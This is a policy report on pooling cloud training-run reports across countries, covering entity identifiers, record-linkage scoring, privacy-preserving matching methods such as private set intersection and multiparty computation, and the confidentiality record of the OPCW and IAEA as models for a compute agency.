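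Large firms were much more likely to have a code. In early figures from a European database of bank loans, 7% of borrowers had a code, but they owed 48% of the money. The parents of the largest groups generally had codes, but many of their subsidiaries did not. Coverage also varied by region. One large international bank found codes for 69% of its European customers, 29% of its American ones and 4% of those in Asia and the Pacific.

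Regulators have had less success in keeping the records up to date. China made the code compulsory in finance under a strategy launched in 2020. Largely as a result, active codes in Asia rose from 66,000 in 2019 to 377,000 in September 2024, according to the FSB's *Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2024). But China's non-renewal rate was 97.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the highest that GLEIF recorded. Japan's renewal rate was 89.8%. European rules require parties to derivatives to renew their own codes, and in 2019 fewer than 1% of the codes in their reports had lapsed. A cloud rule should therefore require a current code throughout the contract, not only at signing.

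GLEIF gives its data an average quality score of 99.99 out of 100. This suggests that the records are well formed and consistent, but a record that names no parent can still satisfy the rules if it includes an accepted reason for the omission.

British market regulators have used the code for a task much like the search for split runs. A firm that wants to manipulate a market may place orders with several brokers, whose reports used to identify it in different ways. Once European rules required the code in these reports, the regulators could combine a firm's orders more reliably. French regulators went further and wrote software that looks for firms that repeatedly make suspicious trades.

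Even when two reports use the same customer code, their other details may not match. ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, checks whether reports about derivatives can be paired with one another. About 30% could not be paired in mid-2024, shortly after new reporting rules took effect, and 10–12% still could not at the end of 2025 (ESMA, 2026). These figures measure failures to pair trades, not errors in the codes, but they suggest that a pool would need a common format for dates, contracts and amounts of compute as well as for customers.

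Cloud regulators would have some advantages over financial ones. The code's $65 cost, which small companies complained about, is negligible to a customer that spends a million dollars on chips. A pool would also cover hundreds or thousands of customers rather than millions. Providers could refuse to supply anyone without a code, as the European markets regulator suggested financial firms do with clients who had not obtained one.

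### Matching without a common code

Some reports would still lack a code, particularly in the first years. Statisticians have a standard method for matching such records, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969. It compares two records field by field and gives each field a weight. If a field agrees, its weight is log2(m/u), where m is the chance of agreement if the two records concern the same customer, and u is the chance if they don't. If a field differs, its weight is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The pair's score is the sum of the weights.

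Suppose names agree in 90% of true matches and 0.1% of false ones. A shared name is then 900 times as likely in a true match, and its weight is log2(0.9/0.001), or 9.8. If countries agree in 95% of true matches and 5% of false ones, a shared country is 19 times as likely in a true match and adds 4.2. Together the two fields score 14.1, meaning this much agreement is 17,100 times as likely for a true match as for a false one.

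Agreement on name and country is not conclusive, because false pairs vastly outnumber true ones. If 20 of the 19,900 pairs among 200 reports are true matches, the odds against any one pair are 994 to 1 before anyone looks at the names. Agreement on name and country changes the odds to about 17 to 1 in favour. The method would find about 17 of the 20 true matches and one false one.

With 2,000 reports and 200 true matches, matching on the same fields would find 171 true matches and 100 false ones. The fields are as informative as before, but there are a hundred times as many false pairs and only ten times as many true ones. A pool with a low reporting threshold would therefore need more fields, or more informative ones.

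The weights also depend on assumptions that often don't hold for real data. The method treats the fields as independent, but companies in the same country tend to have similar names, so a match on both country and name counts some of the evidence twice. A match on a distinctive name should also count for more than a match on "Global AI Solutions". The agency has to estimate m from pairs it already knows are true matches, and most of those would come from customers who were not trying to hide.

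### Three customers

The first test case is an honest multinational that rents chips in countries A, B and C through three subsidiaries. An LEI for each subsidiary would not be enough, because each has a different code and matching by code alone would count them as three customers. Matching by name and country might also fail, because the subsidiaries have slightly different names and are in different countries.

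A cloud rule could solve this by requiring each report to include two codes, one for the company that signed the contract and one for its ultimate parent. Providers would have to refuse large orders until they had both, even where GLEIF would accept a reason for not naming the parent. If a branch signed the contract, the rule should require the head office's code, since European regulators found that some firms wrongly reported a branch's code. A joint venture should list each of its main owners. The agency could then link the three reports almost automatically.

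If a developer buys cloud computing through a reseller, the provider's report might give an accurate code for the reseller instead of the developer. The rule would have to require resellers to obtain the final customer's code and pass it to the provider, through any other resellers in between. Each report would also need a contract number and, to avoid double counting, the location of the chips.

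Dutch financial regulators have shown that this can work by using the LEI to join different firms' reports and reconstruct the chain of companies through which an order had passed. A reseller may not want to reveal its clients to a provider that could win them over, but it could send their codes directly to the national authority, with the contract number as the link. For a reseller outside the participating countries, the provider could make disclosure a condition of the contract.

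The rule would also have to deal with customers who are not companies. Individuals generally can't get an LEI, although GLEIF's *Questions and Answers* notes an exception for people acting in a business capacity. The simplest solution would be to let providers sell compute above the reporting threshold only to customers with a code.

Two firms are hardest to link when their common owner wants to stay hidden. Each firm can obtain a valid LEI and truthfully report that an individual controls it, so the codes would not link them. Their names and countries would not link them either, because the owner has deliberately chosen different ones. In the example above, those two differences give the pair a score of −7.6, so the method would reject a true match with high confidence.

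Details that are harder to change could reverse this. The figures for the last two fields below are only illustrative:

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.9 | 0.001 | 9.8 | −3.3 |
| Country | 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.2 | −4.2 |
| Payment account | 0.3 | 0.00001 | 14.9 | −0.5 |
| Starting week | 0.8 | 0.02 | 5.3 | −2.3 |

Many companies in the same group pay from different accounts, so different accounts are only weak evidence that two customers are unrelated. But unrelated companies almost never share an account, so a shared account is very strong evidence that they are the same customer. It would raise the two firms' score from −7.6 to 7.3. With 200 reports, a score of 7.3 means only about a 14% chance that they are the same customer, which is enough to justify a question but not an accusation. If they also started training in the same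 week, the score would be 12.6 and the chance about 86%.

To let authorities match customers across countries, a cloud rule would have to require know-your-customer checks. Reports would need the payment accounts and, for each person who owns or controls the customer, their full name in the original script, date of birth and nationality. Authorities might be able to compare these details in encrypted form. Providers should also repeat the checks when ownership changes, because a company could pass them honestly and later be taken over by a new owner.

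Reporting only high-risk customers, as Egan and Heim propose, would prevent the comparison, because each of the two firms might look harmless on its own and so go unreported. Providers would have to pass on at least the owners' details and payment accounts for every customer above the threshold.

Even then, the owner could put relatives or paid nominees in charge of the two firms. If the payments and dates also differed, the reports would share no field that could link the firms, even if every provider had reported accurately.

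## Matching customer records without revealing them

The details that best show whether two customers have the same owner, such as payment accounts and dates of birth, are also the ones authorities would be most reluctant to send abroad. Authorities may not have to send these details in readable form. Several methods let them compare coded records and learn only whether they share a customer, or whether that customer's total compute has reached a threshold. European financial intelligence units have used one of these methods for more than a decade.

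### Hashed names

The simplest method replaces each name with a hash, a fixed-length code that a standard formula calculates from the name. The same name always gives the same hash, and nobody can run the formula backwards to recover the name. If the authorities in countries A and B exchange lists of hashes and find the same hash on both, they know the same customer appears in both countries' records.

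Anyone who receives the list of hashed names can hash likely names and look for matches. Using entity identifiers instead of names wouldn't help, because GLEIF publishes all 3.4 million of them. A laptop that calculates a million hashes a second could hash them all in under four seconds. The authorities could choose a much slower formula, but few companies train very large models, so a rival would have few names to test. Even if each hash took a second, testing 500 likely developers would take about eight minutes.

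The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long told companies not to describe hashed data as anonymous, and repeated the point in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024). DLA Piper's *FTC reiterates that hashed and pseudonymized data is still identifiable data* (2024) quotes the FTC's warning that hashes can still identify users. For example, the recipient of hashed data from the online counselling service BetterHelp could recover users' email addresses, according to JD Supra's *Hashing Doesn't Mean De-Identifying*.

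The authorities could mix a secret key into each name before hashing it, so that a thief without the key couldn't test guesses. But every authority in the pool would need the key to produce comparable hashes, so any of them could still test guesses about the others' customers.

### Filters, as in FIU.net and FCInet

A filter hides individual records better because it combines them into a single code. The European Union's financial intelligence units make hit/no-hit comparisons this way over their network, FIU.net, using Ma³tch, a tool the Dutch justice ministry developed.

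Geelhoed and Hoving (2021), in *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations*, explain the principle with a simplified example. The software turns each suspect's name and date of birth into seven numbers, none above 30. One might be how often the letter N occurs, and another the product of the last two digits of the year of birth. The software then puts the numbers from three suspects into one list, without recording whose they are. The filter is a string of 30 ones and zeros showing which numbers are on the list. In the example, the list contains 17 different numbers.

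The recipient converts each of its own suspects into seven numbers by the same rules and looks for them in the filter. If any number is missing, the sender has no record of that suspect under that name and date of birth. If all seven are there, the sender probably has one, though an unrelated suspect's numbers could all be in the filter by coincidence. If the numbers were random, the chance of that would be (17/30)^7, or about 2%.

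The real rules are more complicated, and the sender can choose the false-match rate, from perhaps 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 7 or more. Suppose A checks 200 customers against B's filter and two of them are in B's records. At 1 in 1,000, A would find both and probably no false matches. At 1 in 7, it would also get about 28 false matches, so each hit would have only a 7% chance of being real. A cautious government might prefer the higher rate because it makes every hit deniable, but A would then have to follow up about 30 hits to find the two customers.

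False matches do not hide an absence. If any of a well-known developer's numbers is missing from B's filter, A can be sure that B has no record of the developer under that name. Regular updates may also weaken the protection. If each new filter produced its errors independently, a name missing from B's records would falsely match two 1-in-7 filters only once in 49 attempts.

Members can test guesses against a filter much as they can against hashes. Geelhoed and Hoving note that the recipient isn't limited to checking the kind of suspect the sender selected. The sender also isn't told when there is a hit. This keeps the recipient's investigations secret, but it would make it hard for B to discover that A was running every major AI developer through B's filter.

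FIU.net has operated since 2002. After its repeated breakdowns, a new version went live on 3 February 2025. Global Government Fintech's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025) reports that all 27 member states' units used the network at that point, as did Norway's unit and Europol, the EU's police agency. Liechtenstein and Iceland were due to join. The improvements that the European Commission announced were in speed, stability, flexibility and security, none of which shows how many hits are correct. (The Egmont Group's planned matching system would bring something similar to a much larger network.)

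The European Union's *Article 30 Protected channels of communication* (2024), part of an anti-money-laundering directive, requires member states to ensure that their financial intelligence units can compare the data they make available on FIU.net with other units' data. The article doesn't set how much data a unit must make available, so a unit might comply while contributing very little. An AI agreement could avoid this by specifying which records each authority must include.

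The European Union's *Article 73 Transitional management of FIU.net* (2024) gives the Commission until 10 July 2027 to hand FIU.net over to the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA). AMLA will be able to suspend a financial intelligence unit's access if it has grounds to believe that the access endangers the security of the information, including because of doubts about the unit's independence. AMLA's *Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2026) also includes plans for mediation in disputes between units. A matching network for training-run reports would probably need a similar manager even if each country kept its own files.

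FCInet uses Ma³tch for tax and criminal investigations and is not limited to the EU. Dutch and British tax investigators started it and tested it with their Belgian counterparts. Members send filters directly to one another. A sender can choose different records and a different error rate for each partner, and can delete the filter later. B could therefore send a rival a filter with a higher error rate than the one it sends an ally.

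FCInet paid Geelhoed and Hoving to assess whether this was legal. In 2013, Balboni and Macenaite had argued that Ma³tch compared completely anonymous profiles, so data protection duties did not apply. Geelhoed and Hoving disagree because the members share the algorithms and use the filters to recognise people, even though an outsider might learn nothing from a stolen filter. They conclude that a hit transfers personal data, but they could not agree whether the filter is personal data from the start or only once it produces a hit.

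They also advised FCInet to keep tax and criminal investigations apart, and it now runs a separate network for each. A compute pool might face the same issue if one authority collected reports to supervise AI safety and another to enforce export controls.

### Comparing lists with two secret keys

Private set intersection lets two authorities find the entries their lists share without giving either one data it could use to test guesses on its own. In one common version, each authority raises its customers' numbers to a secret power and keeps only the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number. Applying both authorities' powers gives the same result in either order.

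For example, suppose the prime is 23, A's secret power is 3, B's is 5, and both have customer number 4:

1. A calculates 4^3 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, and sends 18 to B.
2. B raises 18 to the power of 5, which leaves a remainder of 3, and returns the 3.
3. B also calculates 4^5 = 1,024 for its own customer, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to A.
4. A raises 12 to the power of 3 and again gets a remainder of 3, so it knows that the customer is on both lists.

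A real system would use far larger numbers, because anyone could work out powers as small as these. If the customer were not on B's list, A would see only a meaningless number. A could not test guesses against that number alone, because it would not know B's secret power. To check whether B has a particular customer, A must include that customer in the list it submits. B can see how many entries A submits, so it can limit the number.

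B doesn't learn which entries matched unless A tells it or they repeat the procedure in the other direction. The comparison produces almost no false matches, but it finds only identical entries, so the authorities would need to use entity identifiers or cleaned-up names.

With 30 authorities, checking every pair of lists would take 435 comparisons. That is manageable for lists of a few hundred customers, and the computers could do it automatically.

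### Testing a total without revealing its parts

Finding a shared customer doesn't show how much compute that customer used. In the earlier example, a developer split a run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP equally between A, B and C, and the authorities wanted to know whether the total reached 10^26. In units of 10^25 FLOP, each authority's figure is 4 and the threshold is 10.

Secure multiparty computation lets cloud providers match customer records without disclosing their own figures. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (Li, Ranbaduge and Ng, 2024) describes it as a joint calculation in which each participant learns only the agreed result and whatever can be inferred from it.

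Each authority splits its 4 into three shares, two of them random. The shares add up to 4 after subtracting as many multiples of 101 as possible. A might choose 37 and 81, and would then need 88, because 37 + 81 + 88 = 206, which is 4 more than 2 × 101. Each authority keeps one share and sends one to each of the others:

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 4 | 37 | 81 | 88 |
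| B's figure, 4 | 12 | 55 | 38 |
| C's figure, 4 | 90 | 23 | 93 |
| Sum, less multiples of 101 | 38 | 58 | 17 |

The three sums add up to 113, and subtracting 101 gives the true total, 12. B has seen only the 81 from A. Any other number from 0 to 100 was equally likely, so B has learned nothing about A's figure.

If the authorities published their sums, though, all three would learn that the total was 12. A could subtract its own 4 and find out that B and C had 8 between them. To learn only whether the total reaches 10, they keep the total, t, in shares and calculate:

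[t × (t − 1) × (t − 2) × … × (t − 9)]^100

They again keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. If t is between 0 and 9, one of the factors is zero, so the answer is 0. If t is between 10 and 100, none of the factors is zero. Because 101 is prime, the hundredth power of the product always leaves a remainder of 1, which is all the authorities reveal.

Adding shared numbers is easy, but multiplying them takes an extra step. To multiply x by y, the authorities first prepare shares of two random numbers, u and v, and of their product, uv. They then reveal x − u and y − v, which look random because nobody knows u or v. This gives them everything they need for:

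xy = uv + (x − u)v + (y − v)u + (x − u)(y − v)

Each authority can work out its share of xy from its shares of uv, u and v and the two numbers they have revealed.

The calculation so far assumes that the three figures belong to the same customer. Li and colleagues propose a system that would also match the records without revealing them. It would run the analysis on encrypted data and decrypt data only for the few entities that looked suspicious. In a compute pool, a customer active in all three countries would remain hidden if its total was below the threshold.

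This method could make a low reporting threshold more acceptable. Authority A could collect a report on every job above 10^24 FLOP, and the other authorities would learn about a customer only if its jobs together reached 10^26 FLOP. The authorities could also use the method to calculate the match scores from the previous section, adding up the weights for names, payment accounts and dates without showing one another those details.

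Homomorphic encryption can do part of the same work by allowing calculations on encrypted numbers. An international agency could add the authorities' encrypted figures without being able to read them, and whoever had the secret key could decrypt the total. The keyholder could also decrypt any individual figure it obtained, so the authorities would probably want to split the key among themselves.

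The simplest versions of multiparty computation protect against participants who try to learn something from the messages, but only if everyone follows the procedure. Li and colleagues distinguish this from the harder case, in which participants send faulty messages, break off early or manipulate their figures. Rival governments would need a version designed for the harder case, which should prevent one government from getting the answer and then blocking the others from getting it. But even a well-designed system can't detect when an authority enters 4 to hide a larger figure in its records.

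### Secure hardware and the Swift trial

The authorities could avoid most of this mathematics with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that hides data even from the machine's owner. They would agree on a matching program, check the chip's digital signature to confirm that it was running that program, and then send it their encrypted reports. The program could compare owners, dates and misspelt names as easily as an analyst with all the files could, and release only the matches.

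The authorities would then have to trust the chip's maker, which controls the keys behind the signature and could build in a secret way to read the data. The best-known makers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are all American, which would probably worry China. Accidental flaws could also expose the data, since researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from supposedly sealed parts of commercial chips.

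Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, announced the results of trials with 13 financial institutions in September 2025. In one test, the participants checked intelligence about suspicious accounts across borders in real time. This test is the closer parallel to matching customers, but Swift (2025) did not report how many accounts they checked or how often the answers were wrong.

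The other test used federated learning, which trained a shared AI model to recognise fraud from each institution's data without the data leaving the institution. The trial used ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. Swift did not give the detection rates, so this could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. It also gave no rate of false alarms. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

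The trial shows that banks can operate such a system together, but it is weak evidence of how well the system would work on real customers. Federated learning would also help little in finding split runs, because there are no known cases of concealed runs to train a model on.

Google Cloud, a technology partner in the trial, describes a design in which a trusted execution environment coordinates the learning. If Google Cloud hosted a compute pool in the same way, Google's machines would process reports about Google's competitors. The trusted execution environment might protect those reports, but Anthropic and OpenAI would have good reason to ask for a different host.

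The methods compare as follows:

| | Can a member test guesses alone? | False matches between identifiers | Can it add up compute? | Main thing to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed names | Yes | Almost none | No | Everyone who receives the list |
| Filter | Yes | As many as the sender chooses | No | Everyone who receives the filter |
| Private set intersection | No | Almost none | Not in its basic form | That both sides submit genuine lists |
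| Multiparty computation | No | Almost none | Yes | That members enter true figures and don't collude |
| Secure hardware | Only if the program allows it | Depends on the program | Yes | The chip's maker |

Private set intersection seems the best starting point for two authorities that both have entity identifiers. If they also want to find split runs without revealing every shared customer, they will need multiparty computation or secure hardware.

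### What a hit gives away

A hit can reveal a lot even if no file crosses a border. Geelhoed and Hoving point out that a hit also shows the recipient that the sender's selection criteria apply to that person. If the filter contains only people suspected of VAT fraud, a hit reveals the suspicion. Similarly, if B's list contained only customers that used more than 10^25 FLOP in the third quarter of 2026, a hit would give A the customer's country, a minimum amount of compute and the approximate dates, which is much of what a competitor would want from a training-run report. Broader criteria, such as all customers above 10^24 FLOP in the past five years, would reveal less but produce more irrelevant matches.

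Repeated comparisons reveal more than a single one. If A and B compared their lists every week, A would see roughly when each shared customer first crossed the threshold. A could also add the names of foreign developers to its own list and gradually learn where its national companies' rivals were training.

Even the yes-or-no test of a total can leak exact figures. In the example above, A could repeat the test with false figures for itself. If it entered 5, then 2, then 1, the answers would be yes, yes and no, and A could work out that B and C had exactly 8 between them.

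The authorities could prevent this by letting each member enter a figure only once and running all comparisons on a fixed schedule. Cloud providers could also sign each record digitally, and the software could reject any entry without a valid signature, so an authority couldn't invent customers or amounts. A provider controlled by its government might still sign a false record.

Private searches could also protect innocent customers. An authority could use private set intersection to check for a developer in 29 other authorities' lists, then write only to the countries with a match, instead of naming the developer in requests to all 29.

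### Following up a hit

These methods can't correct bad records. If a customer uses two front companies with different identifiers, their records won't match, however good the encryption. Mistakes can also be harder to notice when nobody can see the figures. If an official in C typed 40 instead of 4, the total would pass the threshold and none of the other authorities could see why. As with any method that adds up a customer's reports, even a correct total could come from three unrelated models.

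A therefore has to follow a hit with an ordinary request. The same European Union directive (2024) sets much the same requirements for a request as the Egmont Group does, including a link with the other country. A hit would help A show that link, but the request would reveal to B which customer A was interested in, and B might refuse the request.

The answer may not be easy to use either. According to AMLA's *Final Report Draft Implementing Technical Standards* (2026), European units often send one another attachments in different formats and levels of detail, which leads to incomplete information and time-consuming questions. AMLA has drafted common templates with compulsory and optional fields. It announced the final versions in July and said that all exchanges would run through FIU.net (AMLA, 2026). The European Commission must still adopt the templates before they become binding, and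 AMLA has postponed the start of some rules to give units time to adapt their software.

The templates also let the recipient of an answer pass it to any competent authority in its country by default, and a unit that wants tighter limits must explain why. AMLA accepts that this is less secure than banning sharing by default, but prefers it because it avoids repeated requests for permission. For training-run reports, a default ban might be safer, since a ministry that promotes its country's AI companies could receive them.

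AMLA proposes that when units forward reports without a request, some exchanges begin with only selected data from the original. After a hit, a compute pool's software could similarly release the job's dates and approximate size at once, while B decided whether to send the customer's full record. A would then know within minutes whether the jobs overlapped, instead of waiting weeks for a reply.

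## Whether an international agency can keep commercial secrets

Encrypted matching can show that two authorities share a customer, but somebody still has to read the records behind the match. If an international agency reads them, cloud providers and their customers will want to know whether its staff can keep them confidential. Two agencies have long experience with sensitive information from private industry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began work in 1997, and the IAEA has used its standard agreement for inspecting civilian nuclear facilities since the early 1970s.

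### What chemical firms declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it covers into three lists, called schedules. Many of them also go into ordinary products such as dyes, pesticides and plastics. Firms that handle these chemicals report to a national authority, which sends declarations to the OPCW in The Hague.

If a plant makes, processes or consumes more than a set quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical, usually one tonne a year, the state must declare the plant's name, owner, location and capacity. It must also declare how much of the chemical the plant made, used, imported and exported in the past year, and the plant's plans for the next year. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk, the state need only give a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Declarations of past production are due 90 days after the end of the year, and declarations of planned production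 60 days before the year begins.

Competing chemical firms have been sending their production plans abroad for almost thirty years. But a chemical plant's output tends to change slowly, and competitors can often estimate it, whereas the dates of a training run may show when an unannounced product will be ready.

The convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the OPCW to routinely give the declarations to the other member states, so that each can check that the rest are complying. The OPCW distributes redacted versions twice a year. States can choose to receive these through an online system for secure transfers (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW planned to send its latest annual verification report the same way (OPCW, 2026).

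The system also carries notes about "transfer discrepancies", cases in which one country's declared exports of a chemical don't match another's declared imports. The agency pools the two governments' reports of the same trade, compares them, and asks the governments to explain any difference.

Sending declarations to every member creates more places from which they can leak, as the theft of foreign tax records in Bulgaria showed. Redaction limits the damage. A compute agency could go further by sending its members only the results of its searches.

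### Who may read what

OPCW (2017) sets out three levels of secrecy in its policy on confidentiality:

| Level | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a firm or the convention | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes, inspection reports |
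| Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Process diagrams, samples, a detailed list of customers and the quantities sold to each |

The state that supplies a declaration chooses one of the three classification levels for it, and the OPCW's Director-General picks a provisional level if the state doesn't. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date. A state can't use classification to hide a violation or to stop the OPCW from sharing information the treaty requires it to share.

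A training-run report closely resembles the last example in the table, since it names a customer and how much compute it bought. The OPCW normally needs such lists only during an inspection, and the policy allows them to stay at the plant. A central register of training-run reports would therefore hold the kind of commercial information that the OPCW can mostly avoid storing.

Access depends on what each employee needs to know. Every job description must specify the confidential information that the job requires. A country must receive at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets clearance to read confidential information about activities there. As far as possible, staff must store information in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant it concerns.

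Employees sign secrecy agreements that bar them from revealing confidential information during their employment and for five years afterward. The dates of a training run usually lose their value much sooner than that. For a compute agency, an analyst who leaves to work for an AI company would be a harder case. The analyst could follow the letter of the agreement, disclose no documents, and still guide the new employer using what they remembered about its competitors. The agency would probably also need to require a waiting period before such moves.

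### Inspections that leave the papers behind

During a routine inspection, the state can point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that lets them do their job, and may not record unrelated information they happen to see. They can read plans and photographs at the plant, and these are then locked away again. The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

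The convention has more detailed rules for a challenge inspection, which one member can demand if it suspects another of cheating. Under these rules, called "managed access", the inspected state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also have inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns in some other way. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well this would work in a serious dispute.

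Managed access could suit a data centre better than a chemical plant, because the relevant evidence in a data centre is mostly in logs. Suppose the agency suspects that a job in country B is part of a split run. An inspector could read the customer's usage records on the provider's premises, with other tenants' names covered, and take away only the dates and total usage. If the provider refused to show the usage of a second account, the inspector could ask to see who paid for that account instead.

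This would protect commercial customers reasonably well, but a site that also hosts military work would be harder to protect. Harack and colleagues call this a trade-off between transparency and security, because a state may believe that being open enough to prove compliance makes it less safe. Their best practices include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites. A government that followed this advice would have less reason to keep inspectors out of a commercial data centre.

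### The nuclear agency keeps the data and reports its findings

Greco (1991) wrote *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty, and looked first to the IAEA's safeguards for an existing arrangement. The IAEA shares much less of the information it receives than the OPCW does.

The IAEA's standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not pass information from a state's declarations to other governments or to the public. It can give specific information only to staff who need it and to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, and only as far as the agency's work requires. It may publish summaries of a country's nuclear material if the Board and the states concerned agree.

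States report changes in their stocks of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the changes happen. That schedule would suit training runs far better than the chemical agency's yearly declarations. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can examine the drawings on the state's own premises.

Many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that adds declarations about research, exports of nuclear equipment and the state's general plans for the next ten years. It requires a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets, which the Board must approve and periodically review. It also lets states insist on managed access to protect commercially sensitive information.

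The agency keeps these declarations on a secure network separate from its ordinary office computers. Each year it gives the Board a confidential report on whether it could confirm that countries were keeping their nuclear material in peaceful use, and it publishes a summary. Other governments learn the inspectors' conclusions about a country but don't normally see what each of its companies declared.

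For training-run reports, the nuclear arrangement looks clearly better. A's authority needs to know that one of its customers was part of a larger run, and it can learn this without reading every other customer's file. But members can't repeat the analysis, so they must trust the agency's analysts. If the agency reports no split runs for three years, a suspicious government won't know whether there were none, the staff missed them or somebody suppressed them.

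### What got out

On 13 April 2018, Dutch officials caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car park next to its headquarters. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, said this was not the first attempt to target the organisation, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them* (2026), an article on a website about the Middle East.

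The next day, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, read aloud from a confidential report by a laboratory that had helped the OPCW investigate the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England. Lavrov said the report mentioned BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, and suggested that it, rather than a Russian nerve agent, had poisoned the Skripals. A few days later, the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had sent to check the laboratories' work. A member government had publicised a secret and given a misleading account of it, and the OPCW had to reveal more about its methods to correct the record.

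Something similar could happen with training-run reports. If an official leaked a report showing that a rival's company had used 10^26 FLOP, the agency would have to disclose more about the customer to explain that the run had failed or that the figure counted the same chips twice.

The OPCW's best-documented breach came from insiders. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concerns two former inspectors who had worked on its inquiry into a chemical attack in Douma, Syria. One of them wrote his own assessment of two gas cylinders from the site. He gave university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected files, exchanged drafts with them through a personal Gmail account, and showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. The assessment appeared on a website in May 2019. The other inspector continued to discuss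 Highly Protected information with staff after he had left.

Outside investigators interviewed 29 people between July 2019 and February 2020, but neither man cooperated. The investigators concluded that both had deliberately broken the rules, but couldn't establish who had sent the assessment to the website. If a training-run report leaked, an investigation that long might not finish until the run was over and the model was on sale.

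The second inspector, Brendan Whelan, says he was trying to expose the suppression of evidence about Douma. He challenged his punishment before the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. Whelan (2026) reports that the tribunal ordered the OPCW to reverse its decision to sanction him and to pay damages, and he regards the case as confirming his claims. Al-Bab disputes that interpretation because the ruling concerned the fairness of the disciplinary procedure, not what happened in Douma. The tribunal awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had originally sought.

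Whoever is right about Douma, the case shows a problem with strict secrecy. As Al-Bab points out, the OPCW did not explain how its experts reached their conclusions, which left plenty of room for other accounts. An agency that used secret reports to accuse a developer of hiding a training run would have the same problem. It would need to let outsiders whom its members trust check its evidence, and give staff a protected way to complain to those outsiders.

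Many leaks from the IAEA have come after staff passed a report to governments. Journalists regularly obtain the agency's confidential reports on Iran on the day that Board members receive them, as they did with the report of 31 May 2025 on Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. In July 2016 the Associated Press published details of a confidential document, shared by a diplomat, in which Iran had told the agency how it planned to expand enrichment after the first ten years of the 2015 nuclear deal. That plan resembles a training-run report more than the other leaked papers do, because it gave dates and capacity for work that had not yet begun.

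Secrets have also reached the country under inspection. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said in June 2025 that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents some years earlier. A state that knows what inspectors have found can prepare its explanations before they ask. A developer would gain a similar advantage if its government told it which of its front companies the compute agency had linked to it.

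Iran made the opposite accusation the same month, claiming that documents taken from Israel showed the agency had passed secrets to the Israelis, including the names of nuclear scientists. Outsiders had no easy way to authenticate the documents. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, and on 2 July Iran put into effect a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November after the agency's Board criticized it in another resolution.

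Iran had other reasons to stop cooperating, so the accusation of spying may have been largely a pretext. Still, a compute agency should expect similar accusations whenever a member wants to stop reporting. An independently audited log of who had read each file would help the agency answer them.

None of these incidents exposed a chemical firm's customers or a nuclear company's order book. That is mildly encouraging, although undetected thefts wouldn't appear in any list of incidents. The documents that got out were also of great political interest, while few people outside the chemical industry care how much solvent a plant made. Large training runs interest both competitors and governments, so the reports would probably attract more thieves than most chemical declarations do.

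### The most sensitive parts of a training-run report

A report would take up a page or two, but its fields differ greatly in what they give away and how long they remain useful to a thief:

| Field | What a reader could learn | How long it stays sensitive | What a pool would lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and owners | Who is training, including unknown start-ups and government contractors | Often years | The ability to add up one customer's jobs |
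| Amount of compute | Roughly what the run costs and how large the next model is | Mostly until the model's release | The ability to test whether the total is above the level of concern |
| Start and end dates | When a new model may appear | Mostly until the model's release | A clue that links front companies, and the speed of the run |
| Data centre and chip model | Where to spy, and which supplier the customer depends on | As long as the customer uses the site | A way to avoid counting resold compute twice |
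| Payment accounts | Investors and intermediaries | Often years | Some of the best evidence that two firms have the same owner |
| Protection of the trained model, security incidents | How somebody might steal the model | Until the developer fixes the weaknesses | Nothing that helps to find split runs |

The last row contains two items that the US Department of Commerce asked for in its 2024 proposal. A national authority may have good reasons to collect them, but an international pool should leave them out, because they are dangerous and don't help to match or add up jobs.

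The other fields are most revealing in combination. Competitors can do little with the knowledge that somebody will finish a run of 3×10^26 FLOP in June. If they also know the customer, they can bring forward a release or make a better offer to a client who was about to sign. A well-known developer mainly needs to keep the dates and size secret, while a defence ministry's contractor may need to keep its name secret. Knowing that the programme exists remains valuable to a rival after the run ends.

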